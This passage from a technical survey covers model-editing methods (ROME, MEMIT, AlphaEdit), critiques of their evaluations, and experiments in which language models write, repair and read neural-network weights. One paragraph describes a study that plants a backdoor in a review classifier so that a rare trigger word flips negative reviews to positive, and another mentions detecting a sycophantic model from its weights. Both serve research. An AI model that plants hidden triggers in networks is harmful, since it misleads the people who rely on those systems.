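The first step has attracted the most criticism. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where restoring activations had the largest effect for a given fact, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did, and edits could work well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. This is plausible because each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes.

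Guo, Syed and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the usual tracing methods target the wrong parts of the network. They edited only the parts that look up facts about a subject, instead of those with the largest effect on the output. These edits held up better when the question's format changed, and further training was less effective at restoring the old fact. Where an edit is made may therefore affect how robust it is, even if tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

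### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. With the new keys as the columns of K and the missing parts of their values as the columns of R, its update for a layer is:

```
Δ = R·Kᵀ·(C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹
```

C again represents ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving the old behaviour, so unlike ROME, it may not fit every new fact exactly. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts into models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

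Editing again and again is harder than making many edits at once. Take the edited matrix from the small example, with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and use the simple formula to make (1, 1) return (1, 1) again:

```
[0  0]     [ 0.5   0.5]     [0.5  0.5]
[1  1]  +  [−0.5  −0.5]  =  [0.5  0.5]
```

The repair works, but (1, 0) now returns (0.5, 0.5), so the first edit is half undone. The key (0, 1), which had been fine until then, also returns (0.5, 0.5).

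Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found the same kind of damage in language models in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As they made more edits with ROME and MEMIT, the models slowly lost earlier edits and general abilities, then suddenly broke down. With ROME, some edits could ruin a model on their own.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the sudden collapses to ROME's code, which used the averaged key in one part of the formula and the key from a single prompt in another. Using the same key throughout prevented the collapses, but successive edits still caused gradual damage.

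AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), deals with the overlap directly. It projects each update onto directions that the keys to be preserved do not use, so that Δk is zero for those keys. If (1, 1) is the only key to preserve in the small example, then u must be (1, −1):

```
[1  0]     [−1   1]     [0  1]
[0  1]  +  [ 1  −1]  =  [1  0]
```

This matrix returns (0, 1) for (1, 0) and still returns (1, 1) for (1, 1). If the output for (0, 1) also had to stay the same, no edit would be possible, because the two preserved keys span both dimensions. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which leaves more room for edits. But ordinary text uses nearly every direction a little. AlphaEdit treats directions with very little use as free, so it protects existing outputs only approximately. Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection to earlier methods improved those methods'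 performance by 36.7% on average, in tests that included 2,000 edits made in successive batches.

### Tests closer to normal use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that most of these tests were too easy. They edited models to correct their mistakes on ordinary question-answering datasets, then let the edited models answer freely. Edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

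Much of the gap comes from a testing method called teacher forcing. For a three-word answer, the test supplies the correct first word before the model predicts the second, and the correct first two before it predicts the third. An early mistake therefore can't lead to later ones the way it would in normal use. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model would have gone on to contradict itself. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

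*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, defends ordinary fine-tuning, which had long looked like a weak alternative. Earlier comparisons had trained the model on one fact at a time until it learned each, which encourages forgetting. By going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches and tuning only well-chosen matrices, the researchers were able to make 100,000 edits. This method requires having all the facts at hand, and it gives up the main attraction of a formula, the ability to calculate the change directly.

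An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to say that a footballer has moved to a club in a different league, its answer about which league the player is in should also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing methods make such related changes. They often failed to, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

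### Specifying and checking an edit

People have usually carried out such operations with their own Python scripts, which are hard for others to check. BrainSurgery, a tool that Barmina and colleagues released in June 2026, replaces the script with a written plan. In the plan, the user names the weights to change, lists the operations in order and sets conditions the result must meet, such as a matrix having a certain shape or part of it being unchanged. The tool can also list every difference between two models.

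Barmina and colleagues wrote a separate program to check 13 test cases. All 679 resulting arrays of weights were exactly right, and the 664 that were supposed to stay the same did. They also had AI coding agents write plans in 360 sessions, and every session eventually produced a correct result. Claude models succeeded on the first run 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 72.2% of the time, compared with 98.9% with Python, which it presumably knew better. An interruption while the tool is saving can leave an incomplete model behind.

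BrainSurgery confirms that the file has changed as planned, but it does not choose the edit or show whether the edit is safe. Checking safety requires testing the model's behaviour, and average scores are not enough. In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a classifier of film reviews to call a negative review positive whenever it contained a certain rare word. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, from 93.59% to 93.26%. But the model's scores on individual reviews before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.70, so it was getting different reviews right and wrong. When they changed just 1,000 of the 110 million weights, the rare word still made the model call negative reviews positive, and the correlation was 0.94.

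A program can also learn which changes to make from such test scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026), a small network proposes changes to one layer of another network and receives a reward for reaching the goal while preserving other abilities. It is given the weights and the reward but no gradients. One experiment aimed to make a classifier of handwritten digits forget the number 7. Its accuracy on sevens fell from 91% to 0%, while accuracy on the other digits rose slightly, from 92.4% to about 93.8%. The classifier no longer labels sevens correctly, but it may still be able to tell them apart from other digits internally.

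The second experiment used a toxic-comment detector that had learned to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. The learned edits raised its accuracy on a test for this bias from 54.5% to about 62%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from 79.7% to about 75%. Malik describes this as maintaining general performance, although the loss is more than half the size of the gain. Fine-tuning on unbiased data gave 60.6% on the bias test and 73.7% on ordinary comments, and the differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

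## Can a network's weights be written or repaired without training?

Someone who already knows a rule for solving a problem can sometimes write it straight into a network's weights. This version of the two-unit network computes the distance between its inputs:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
output = 1·h1 + 1·h2
```

The network gives 1 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2) without any training. Large weights also make yes-or-no decisions possible. For example, two units can act as a switch by computing ReLU(1000·z) − ReLU(1000·z − 1), which is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 when z is at least 0.001.

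One can set a network's weights without gradient descent by applying a known rule, by testing many candidates and keeping the best, or by building on something the network has already learned. Recent experiments often mix these methods, which makes it hard to tell what a success demonstrates.

### From compilers to language models

RASP is a small programming language for describing computations as steps that a transformer can carry out. Some steps collect information from other tokens, as an attention head does, and others transform each token separately, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know exactly how the resulting networks work, they can use them to test interpretability methods. People also set weights by hand, for example in AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit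 numbers. Handmade entries are ranked separately from trained ones.

Until recently, people compiled programs into weights only mechanically or by hand, according to Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute. On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model can do it from a description in ordinary language. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several networks to read, repair or write, and did not allow it to use gradients or training loops. These are the writing and repair experiments:

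| Task | Number of weights | What Astra could use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a car controller | 171,664 | The weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write players for three small video games | About 20,000 each | The rules and source code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a Go player | 1.48 million | Python and up to 50 batches of practice games | Beat a trained network of the same size |
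| Repair a language model | 0.8 billion | Python and up to 50 batches of text | Maths score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

In the post, each batch counts as one forward pass, so 50 passes can mean thousands of games. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) objects to presenting all this as a single ability. Astra worked on the car controller and the video games without tools, but it repaired the language model by writing Python programs and running experiments, much as a human engineer would.

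### Writing a game player from its rules

The video games come from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games that researchers often use to test learning methods. Astra set every weight in a single reply. Takehi and colleagues compared its networks with ones they had trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard form of reinforcement learning:

| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
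|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Astra devised a simple strategy that ignores the bricks and compiled it into a network. The first layer computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and those into the second layer reach values in the hundreds, so that layer's units act as switches like the one above.

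Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling weights from its training data, they also invented two versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, but networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both. In replications of the other games, Astra averaged 66 on Asterix, a little more than before, but only 26 on Seaquest, about half the original score.

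But the comparison with PPO is weak evidence. Goworek and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which a carefully tuned PPO network scored about 679 on Breakout, far above the 25 in the table and above the scores of Astra's networks. The two studies may have used different scoring methods, but the original PPO networks probably played poorly.

Comparing the networks with ordinary code is fairer, and Maier (2026) had noted in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original post lacked this comparison. When Goworek and colleagues asked several models for Python programs instead of weights, the programs always scored higher. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Earlier models could already devise good strategies, so the new ability was translating a strategy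 into weights.

Most networks do jobs that nobody knows how to write as a short program. To test such a job, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any pictures:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Astra's networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average picture of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same design, trained on 60,000 pictures | 96.7% |

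Astra gave the first layer detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and the second layer several hand-drawn patterns for each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of zeros and ones but only 17% to 23% of nines. These rates are well above the 10% that guessing would give, so building in a general idea of what digits look like helps.

The simple classifier in the middle row doesn't need gradient descent either. If x is a picture and m is the average picture of a digit, the squared distance between them is ‖x‖² − 2·m·x + ‖m‖². The first term is the same for every digit, so the nearest average is the one with the highest value of:

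```
score = m·x − ½‖m‖²
```

This is a single layer with m as its weights and −½‖m‖² as its bias. Anyone who has the pictures can write it down directly. Astra lacked data, and even the simplest use of data accounts for the gap between 50% and 82%.

### When the writer can test its work

Go is harder to reduce to one rule. Astra wrote a program about familiar features of the game, such as groups of stones about to be captured, and compiled it into a network with six hidden layers. It could then spend its budget on practice games and keep the changes that won more of them. Against two small PPO networks, the network won 54% to 55% of games without any practice and 81% to 84% after 50 batches. Against a PPO network of its own size, its win rate rose from 26–43% to 70–79%. Compilation alone therefore produced a modest player, and much of its final strength came from trial and error. The opponents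 played without looking ahead, and Takehi and colleagues did not test the network against an established Go program.

Feedback also mattered in an experiment with a real machine. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026), Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable were each asked to write a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor along a path. Both models wrote working controllers, starting from zeros and using 25 simulated trials. An evolution strategy, which tries random changes and keeps good ones, found no working controller in as many trials. The written controllers followed a design that control engineers have long used, so the models began with knowledge that random search lacks. All the written controllers steered the tractor without human intervention, about as accurately as a classic steering rule. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller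 but needed far more simulation. When Fable had to repair a trained controller without any simulation, it succeeded only occasionally.

Access to source code can give a similar advantage. In Hsu and Yen's *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026), a language model wrote networks to control 30 simulated drones that have to recharge in time. None of the drones crashed, while five reinforcement-learning methods lost between 22.6 and 30 drones per run on average. But the language model could read the simulator's rules for energy and charging, which the other methods had to learn from crashes. Hsu and Yen also ran each configuration only once.

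### Repairing a controller

The car controller had been trained, so Astra had to work with weights it had not written. The car had to back up before jumping over a ramp, but the network drove it into the ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

The success rate is solid evidence that this edit worked, but it doesn't show whether Astra corrected the old strategy or installed a new one. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and two other controllers. One edit raised a controller's success rate from 0% to 100% on MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Another edit raised the success rate of a spacecraft controller that hovered instead of landing from 0% to 85.6%. According to Kundu, each edited network carries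 out a known textbook controller. For MountainCar, the rule is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving.

Repairing a network this way is close to writing a new one inside it. Models may differ in how much they change when they make such repairs. Oksanen describes a study by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt the strategies of trained game-playing networks, while Opus 5.5 made small changes.

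### A language model that kept repeating itself

The language model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. According to its documentation, it can get stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines instead of finishing its reasoning. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra's task was to improve the model's maths, and the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it.

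Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained some useful reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u. This is the same method that produces a steering vector.
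3. It chose the MLPs in layers 15 and 19, where each neuron adds a multiple of its own column of weights to the stream.
4. It picked the 64 columns per layer that pushed the stream furthest along u in looping texts, and subtracted a multiple of that push from each.

For a column w, the edit is:

```
w′ = w − α·(u·w)·u
```

Suppose u is (1, 0) and w is (3, 1). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 1) and no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, Astra's final choice, it becomes (−15, 1) and pushes strongly away from it. All the changes in a layer point along u, so together they form a rank-one update. With 1,024 numbers per column, the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

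Astra arrived at the strength and the columns by trial and error on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

The random direction did almost nothing, so u is clearly related to looping. On the final tests, scores rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The share of maths answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

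The edit let Qwen finish reasoning that it could already do, but did not teach it any mathematics. Takehi and colleagues tested this by giving Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a weaker model that rarely loops. Gemma's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

With 25 batches instead of 50, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%. The IFEval score did not rise steadily with the budget. It was 49.0% with 10 batches, 39.9% with 25 and 62.3% with 50. Astra had a single run at each budget, so the best result may owe much to luck.

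### A repair that resembles a change of settings

Looping also depends on the settings used to run the model. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo in which the original Qwen scored 44% on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off and other settings that Alibaba recommends. This makes the edited model's score of 48.1% much less surprising, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because the edited model ran with different settings. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the gain from the edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

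A weight edit can have nearly the same effect as changing a setting, as in Kundu's replication, which used Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra. Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% with budgets of 10, 25 and 50 batches. Claude edited the output rather than the loop direction. It raised the model's effective sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is, and adjusted the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning.

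Halving the scale of the final normalisation has the same effect as doubling the temperature, which requires no understanding of any layer. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the model picks the first with a probability of 88%. Either change reduces the logits to 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. More randomness gives the model more chances to break out of a loop. Kundu found that the rescaling alone gave 20.9% to 22.1% on MATH-500, about a third of the gain, and nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

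Like Astra, Claude could not improve Gemma. The two fixes to Qwen have little in common except that both stop loops, so a higher score is weak evidence that the editor found the cause of the looping.

### Does such a repair need a language model?

Barry noticed that most of Astra's search followed a standard mathematical pattern. Let v hold one number for each column, saying how much of u to add to it. For a token with neuron activations h, the edit then adds (v·h)·u to the stream. It should push looping tokens away from u and leave productive ones alone:

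```
minimise   |v1| + |v2| + …
so that    v·h ≤ −δ      for looping tokens
           |v·h| ≤ ε     for productive tokens
```

This is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve. (Real tokens don't allow every condition to hold at once, so Barry adds a penalty for violations.) Minimising the sum of absolute values makes most entries of v zero, so the program also chooses the columns. Astra's search for v took about eight hours, whereas each linear program took about a minute. Barry kept Astra's layers and tried two loop directions, one from Astra and one from a simple detector of repeated text:

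| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

Astra still contributed the layers and the best direction. ZhiW's *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), by a group at UC San Diego, also found that its short invented texts gave a better direction than Qwen's own answers. The group classifies the edit as activation steering whose strength varies with the current activations, which is accurate because the edit adds the vector u in an amount that depends on h.

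Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, replaces the language model with fixed formulas for calculating edits, one of which is close to MEMIT's. On a looping task from the benchmark *WeightBench*, these formulas scored 0.373, compared with 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yao still sees a role for language models in open-ended tasks, such as designing a controller, where there is nothing to measure yet. In *WeightBench* (2026), no agent repairing a language model came close to a fix fitted by gradient descent.

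### Programs that compute an edit

WeightCode keeps the language model but asks it for something reusable. In Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program p that reads a network's weights W and some information I about the new task, then calculates new weights:

```
W′ = p(W, I)
```

The input I can be a rule, a few demonstrations or some labelled examples. The program may run the network and measure its activations, but it may not use gradients. Claude gets eight checks, each measuring how many new cases a candidate fixes and how many old ones it breaks. This small search selects the best candidate that does little harm.

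The clearest example uses SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk twice". A small transformer had learned to combine most verbs with other words but had seen "jump" only on its own, and it got every combination with "jump" wrong. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added the weights needed to output the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy from 0% to 99.8% without affecting the old commands. Training on new examples generated from the grammar raised accuracy to 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights.

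The rule came from the grammar in the prompt, but the edit could be so small because the transformer could already combine verbs with words like "twice". The edit only had to make it treat "jump" as another verb.

Li, Cui and colleagues also tested image classifiers on noisy or low-contrast pictures. They gave Claude and eight fine-tuning methods the same 64 damaged and 64 clean pictures with labels. Each fine-tuning method could also try eight configurations and had the same limit on damage to clean accuracy. The scores are the gain on damaged pictures plus any change on clean ones, in percentage points, for an ImageNet classifier:

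| Damage | First program | Second program | Best fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +10.47 | +17.62 | +8.67 |
| Low contrast | +8.84 | +14.26 | +3.38 |

The programs did better in every comparison, but the comparisons used very little data. On a smaller vision transformer, full fine-tuning matched the noise program when given 4,096 noisy pictures and 4,096 clean ones. Claude also brings knowledge of image noise from its own training, which fine-tuning on 128 pictures can't supply.

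### A gate against noise

The noise program for the smaller transformer first measures how noise shifts the vectors that represent patches of a picture. It then finds two MLP neurons that do almost nothing on clean pictures and rewrites them as a gate. With z for how far a patch's vector extends in the noise direction, and ReLU in place of the smoother function that the network uses, the gate is:

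```
g = ReLU(k·(z − t)) − ReLU(k·(z − t) − K)
```

With k = 10, t = 2 and K = 1, a patch at z = 1 gives g = 0 and a patch at z = 3 gives g = 10 − 9 = 1. The network subtracts g times the measured shift, so it corrects the second patch and leaves the first unchanged. Two more gates work on a separate vector that the network uses to choose its answer.

Li, Cui and colleagues checked that the gates work as intended. The first gate opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing it cut the total gain from 31.75 points to 10.05, and removing all three gates restored the original accuracy. Keeping the gates always open lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.03 points.

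The choice of neurons for the gate hardly mattered, since two random ones from the same block worked equally well. The gain did depend on access to the trained network, and was only 10.78 points when Claude could see the examples and the network's design but not its weights or outputs. That comparison rests on one session per condition, but it is good evidence that the program used what this particular network had learned.

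Because the program takes its own measurements, it can run again on another network. Li, Cui and colleagues ran ten such programs on networks they had trained separately from different random starting weights. Each program's average gain on these networks was between 83% and 110% of its original gain. Copying the finished edits instead changed accuracy by between −1.42 and +0.01 points, as one would expect with separately trained networks. The noise edit still gained nothing when they matched the networks' units before copying. Copying worked well only between networks that had started from the same pretrained weights.

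A program can still do harm if it ignores earlier edits. One low-contrast program, written for the original network, looked for idle neurons and found the two that held the noise gate, because those neurons are inactive on clean pictures. Running it after the noise program broke the network's answers to 1,224 of 4,000 noisy pictures. Six programs that Claude wrote for the edited network avoided those neurons. They added 5.23 to 14.50 points on low-contrast pictures and hardly affected the noise correction.

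### Training a network to be easier to edit

Another approach is to prepare the network for editing rather than improve the editor. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) first observed how Claude Opus 5.5 edited image classifiers when asked to move one kind of picture, such as a species of bird, to another class, or to correct a recurring mistake. Opus nearly always changed the output layer, which turns the network's final features into one score per class, and its changes were nearly always rank-one.

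Such an edit compares the average features of the pictures to move with those of other pictures. Suppose these are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Only the first feature differs, so the edit uses the direction d = (1, 0). It adds β·d to the weights of the new class and subtracts β·d from those of the old one:

```
W′ = W + β·(e_new − e_old)·dᵀ
```

Here e_new and e_old are columns that pick out the two classes. If the old class leads by 2 on average, setting β = 0.5 raises the new class's score by 1.5 and lowers the old one's by 1.5, so the new class leads by 1. A picture with features (0, 1) keeps its scores, but for one with features (1, 1), the scores of the two classes still shift by 0.5 each, which may be enough to change its label.

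Edit-Ready Training tries to reduce this overlap. During ordinary training, it makes a temporary edit of this kind and measures whether the edit works on other pictures of the same concept and leaves the rest alone. It uses the errors to adjust all the weights by gradient descent, then discards the edit. Only the later edits, which a language model makes, need no gradients.

Ropinski and Kranz scored edits by the share of target pictures that got the right label minus the share of other pictures that the edit disturbed. These are some of the results for two editors:

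| Task and network | Astra, standard training | Astra, Edit-Ready | Opus, standard training | Opus, Edit-Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a bird species, vision transformer | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fix a confusion between classes, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Fix misclassified sketches, vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fix misclassified sketches, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
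| Average of all nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Edit-Ready Training helped most where standard networks were hard to edit and made little difference elsewhere. An older method, which rehearses a few steps of gradient descent instead of a direct edit, averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus. Neither score differed from Edit-Ready Training's by a statistically significant amount, so the benefit may come from rehearsing edits in general.

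Even the successful edits lowered accuracy. An editor's first change typically reduced accuracy on the full test set by 5 to 10 points, and later changes recovered only part of the loss. With every kind of training, a single request left accuracy 3 to 4 points lower than before.

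## Can what a network computes be read from its weights?

A network's weights and wiring determine its output for every possible input. But reading them means finding a description of what the network computes that is shorter than the calculation itself. For the handwritten two-unit network in the previous section, "the distance between x1 and x2" is such a description.

Some researchers have trained one network to examine the weights of another. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024), much of this work tried to recover the second network's training settings or accuracy, which is easier than explaining what that network computes.

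### Multiplying the attention matrices

A single weight has no meaning of its own, but some products of weight matrices do. Elhage and colleagues used such products to analyse small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. In a one-layer model, two products describe what each head does:

```
effect on the logits:  W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E
attention scores:      W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_E
```

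W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_Q, W_K and W_V produce queries, keys and values, W_O writes to the residual stream, and W_U produces the logits. These matrices can be multiplied into two products, W_E W_V W_O W_U and W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the first measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another, and an entry in the second measures how strongly one token attends to another, ignoring position. Rotating the residual stream changes all six matrices, but the rotation cancels out of both products.

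A head copies if attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the first product could look like either of these:

```
copying:  [3  1]     swapping:  [0  2]
          [1  2]                [2  0]
```

Each column stands for the token the head attends to. In the copying matrix, attending to the first token raises its own logit by 3 and the other's by 1. For a real vocabulary, the matrix is far too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues look at its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. A positive eigenvalue means some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. The copying matrix has eigenvalues of about 3.6 and 1.4, and the swapping matrix has 2 and −2. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, which agreed with the largest entries in their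 matrices.

A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

The products also explain some mistakes. A head that has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. It therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

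With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one such matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is known but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Heads in larger models are also harder to describe. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a head that seemed to predict the next item in a sequence, but on ordinary text also copied, made comparisons and produced acronyms.

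### Working out a handmade network

The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. It had about 2,500 linear layers and gave 0 for almost every input, so people could learn very little from its outputs. According to the firm, a student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers and concluded that someone had designed the network by hand.

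Alex started at the end. The last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For a number v and a stored value x, they computed:

```
ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)
```

This is 1 when v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. For example, if v is x + 2, it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The network then added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it could output 1 only if all the numbers matched.

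Alex simplified the rest with changes that didn't alter what the network computes. A unit that only passes on a value can merge with the unit before it, two units with identical inputs can merge with each other, and a ReLU can be removed if its input is never negative. Changes like these reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but a solver still couldn't find an input that made the network output 1.

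Alex finally found a clue in the widths of the layers, which repeated the same pattern 32 times. This suggested a hash function, which turns a text into a fixed-length code that is very hard to reverse. Alex ran texts through the network, compared the values in the second-to-last layer with the results of common hash functions, and found that they matched one called MD5. Alex then traced MD5's variables to individual neurons, closely enough to find a bug that the designers had not known about. Alex found the input that gives 1, which was two English words, by trying combinations from a long word list.

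Reading the weights greatly narrowed the possibilities, but identifying the function still required guessing what a puzzle designer would choose and running the network several times to confirm the guess.

### What a language model can read

Takehi and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do this kind of work. They gave it four networks of about 17,000 weights that had learned to play simple versions of Breakout, Freeway, Pong and Pac-Man, and three small image generators that each draw one shape. It also had to analyse three models with 7.2 million weights that predict text one character at a time, after the researchers had removed their input and output layers. The last task was to tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user. Maier and Honnibal list the results and the tools that Astra had:

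| What Astra had to identify | Tools | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game that a network plays | None | 4 of 4 |
| Shape that a generator draws | None | 3 of 3 |
| Language of a text model, out of three | Python | 6 of 6 |
| Heads that copy, in the same text models | Python | All, with no false alarms |
| Sycophantic model, from weights alone | Python | 0 of 4 |
| Sycophantic model, with attention patterns | Python | 3 of 3 |

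The copying heads are the best evidence, because measurements on the running models confirmed the answers. Astra found them by multiplying matrices as Elhage and colleagues had done, although nobody had mentioned that method to it. The other results are weaker, because Astra was only 48% to 62% confident in its answers about the languages, and guessing would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking the sycophantic model all three times.

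The game result looks less surprising once one knows how the networks receive their input. Each game takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with five input channels whose labels, such as "agent" or "obstacles", were in the prompt. Every cell in every channel feeds 32 hidden units, so the first layer has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights, more than nine tenths of the network. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned them into a heatmap by computing one number for each cell of each channel:

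```
strength = √(w1² + w2² + … + w32²)
```

In the agent channel for Breakout, the strong cells form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, they form a maze. Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the four games from these pictures, though one reader disagreed.

According to Goworek and colleagues, the heatmaps work because a cell's weights receive no gradient and keep their small starting values if nothing ever appears in that cell during training. The first layer's weights therefore show where each kind of object has been.

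Astra still had to find these pictures in a list of numbers, which it seems to be very good at. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it a picture's colour values as plain text, without the width or height, and it correctly guessed the jack of spades.

### New games and shuffled weights

Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test three times for each network. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. The models were therefore using the weights, not just guessing from the prompt. But shuffling can't show how deeply they read the weights, because it destroys the layout along with everything else.

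A much smaller open model can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported success with the same game networks. In the longer test by Goworek and colleagues, that model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

They then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. Astra recovered the layout of each in every run but usually missed how the game works:

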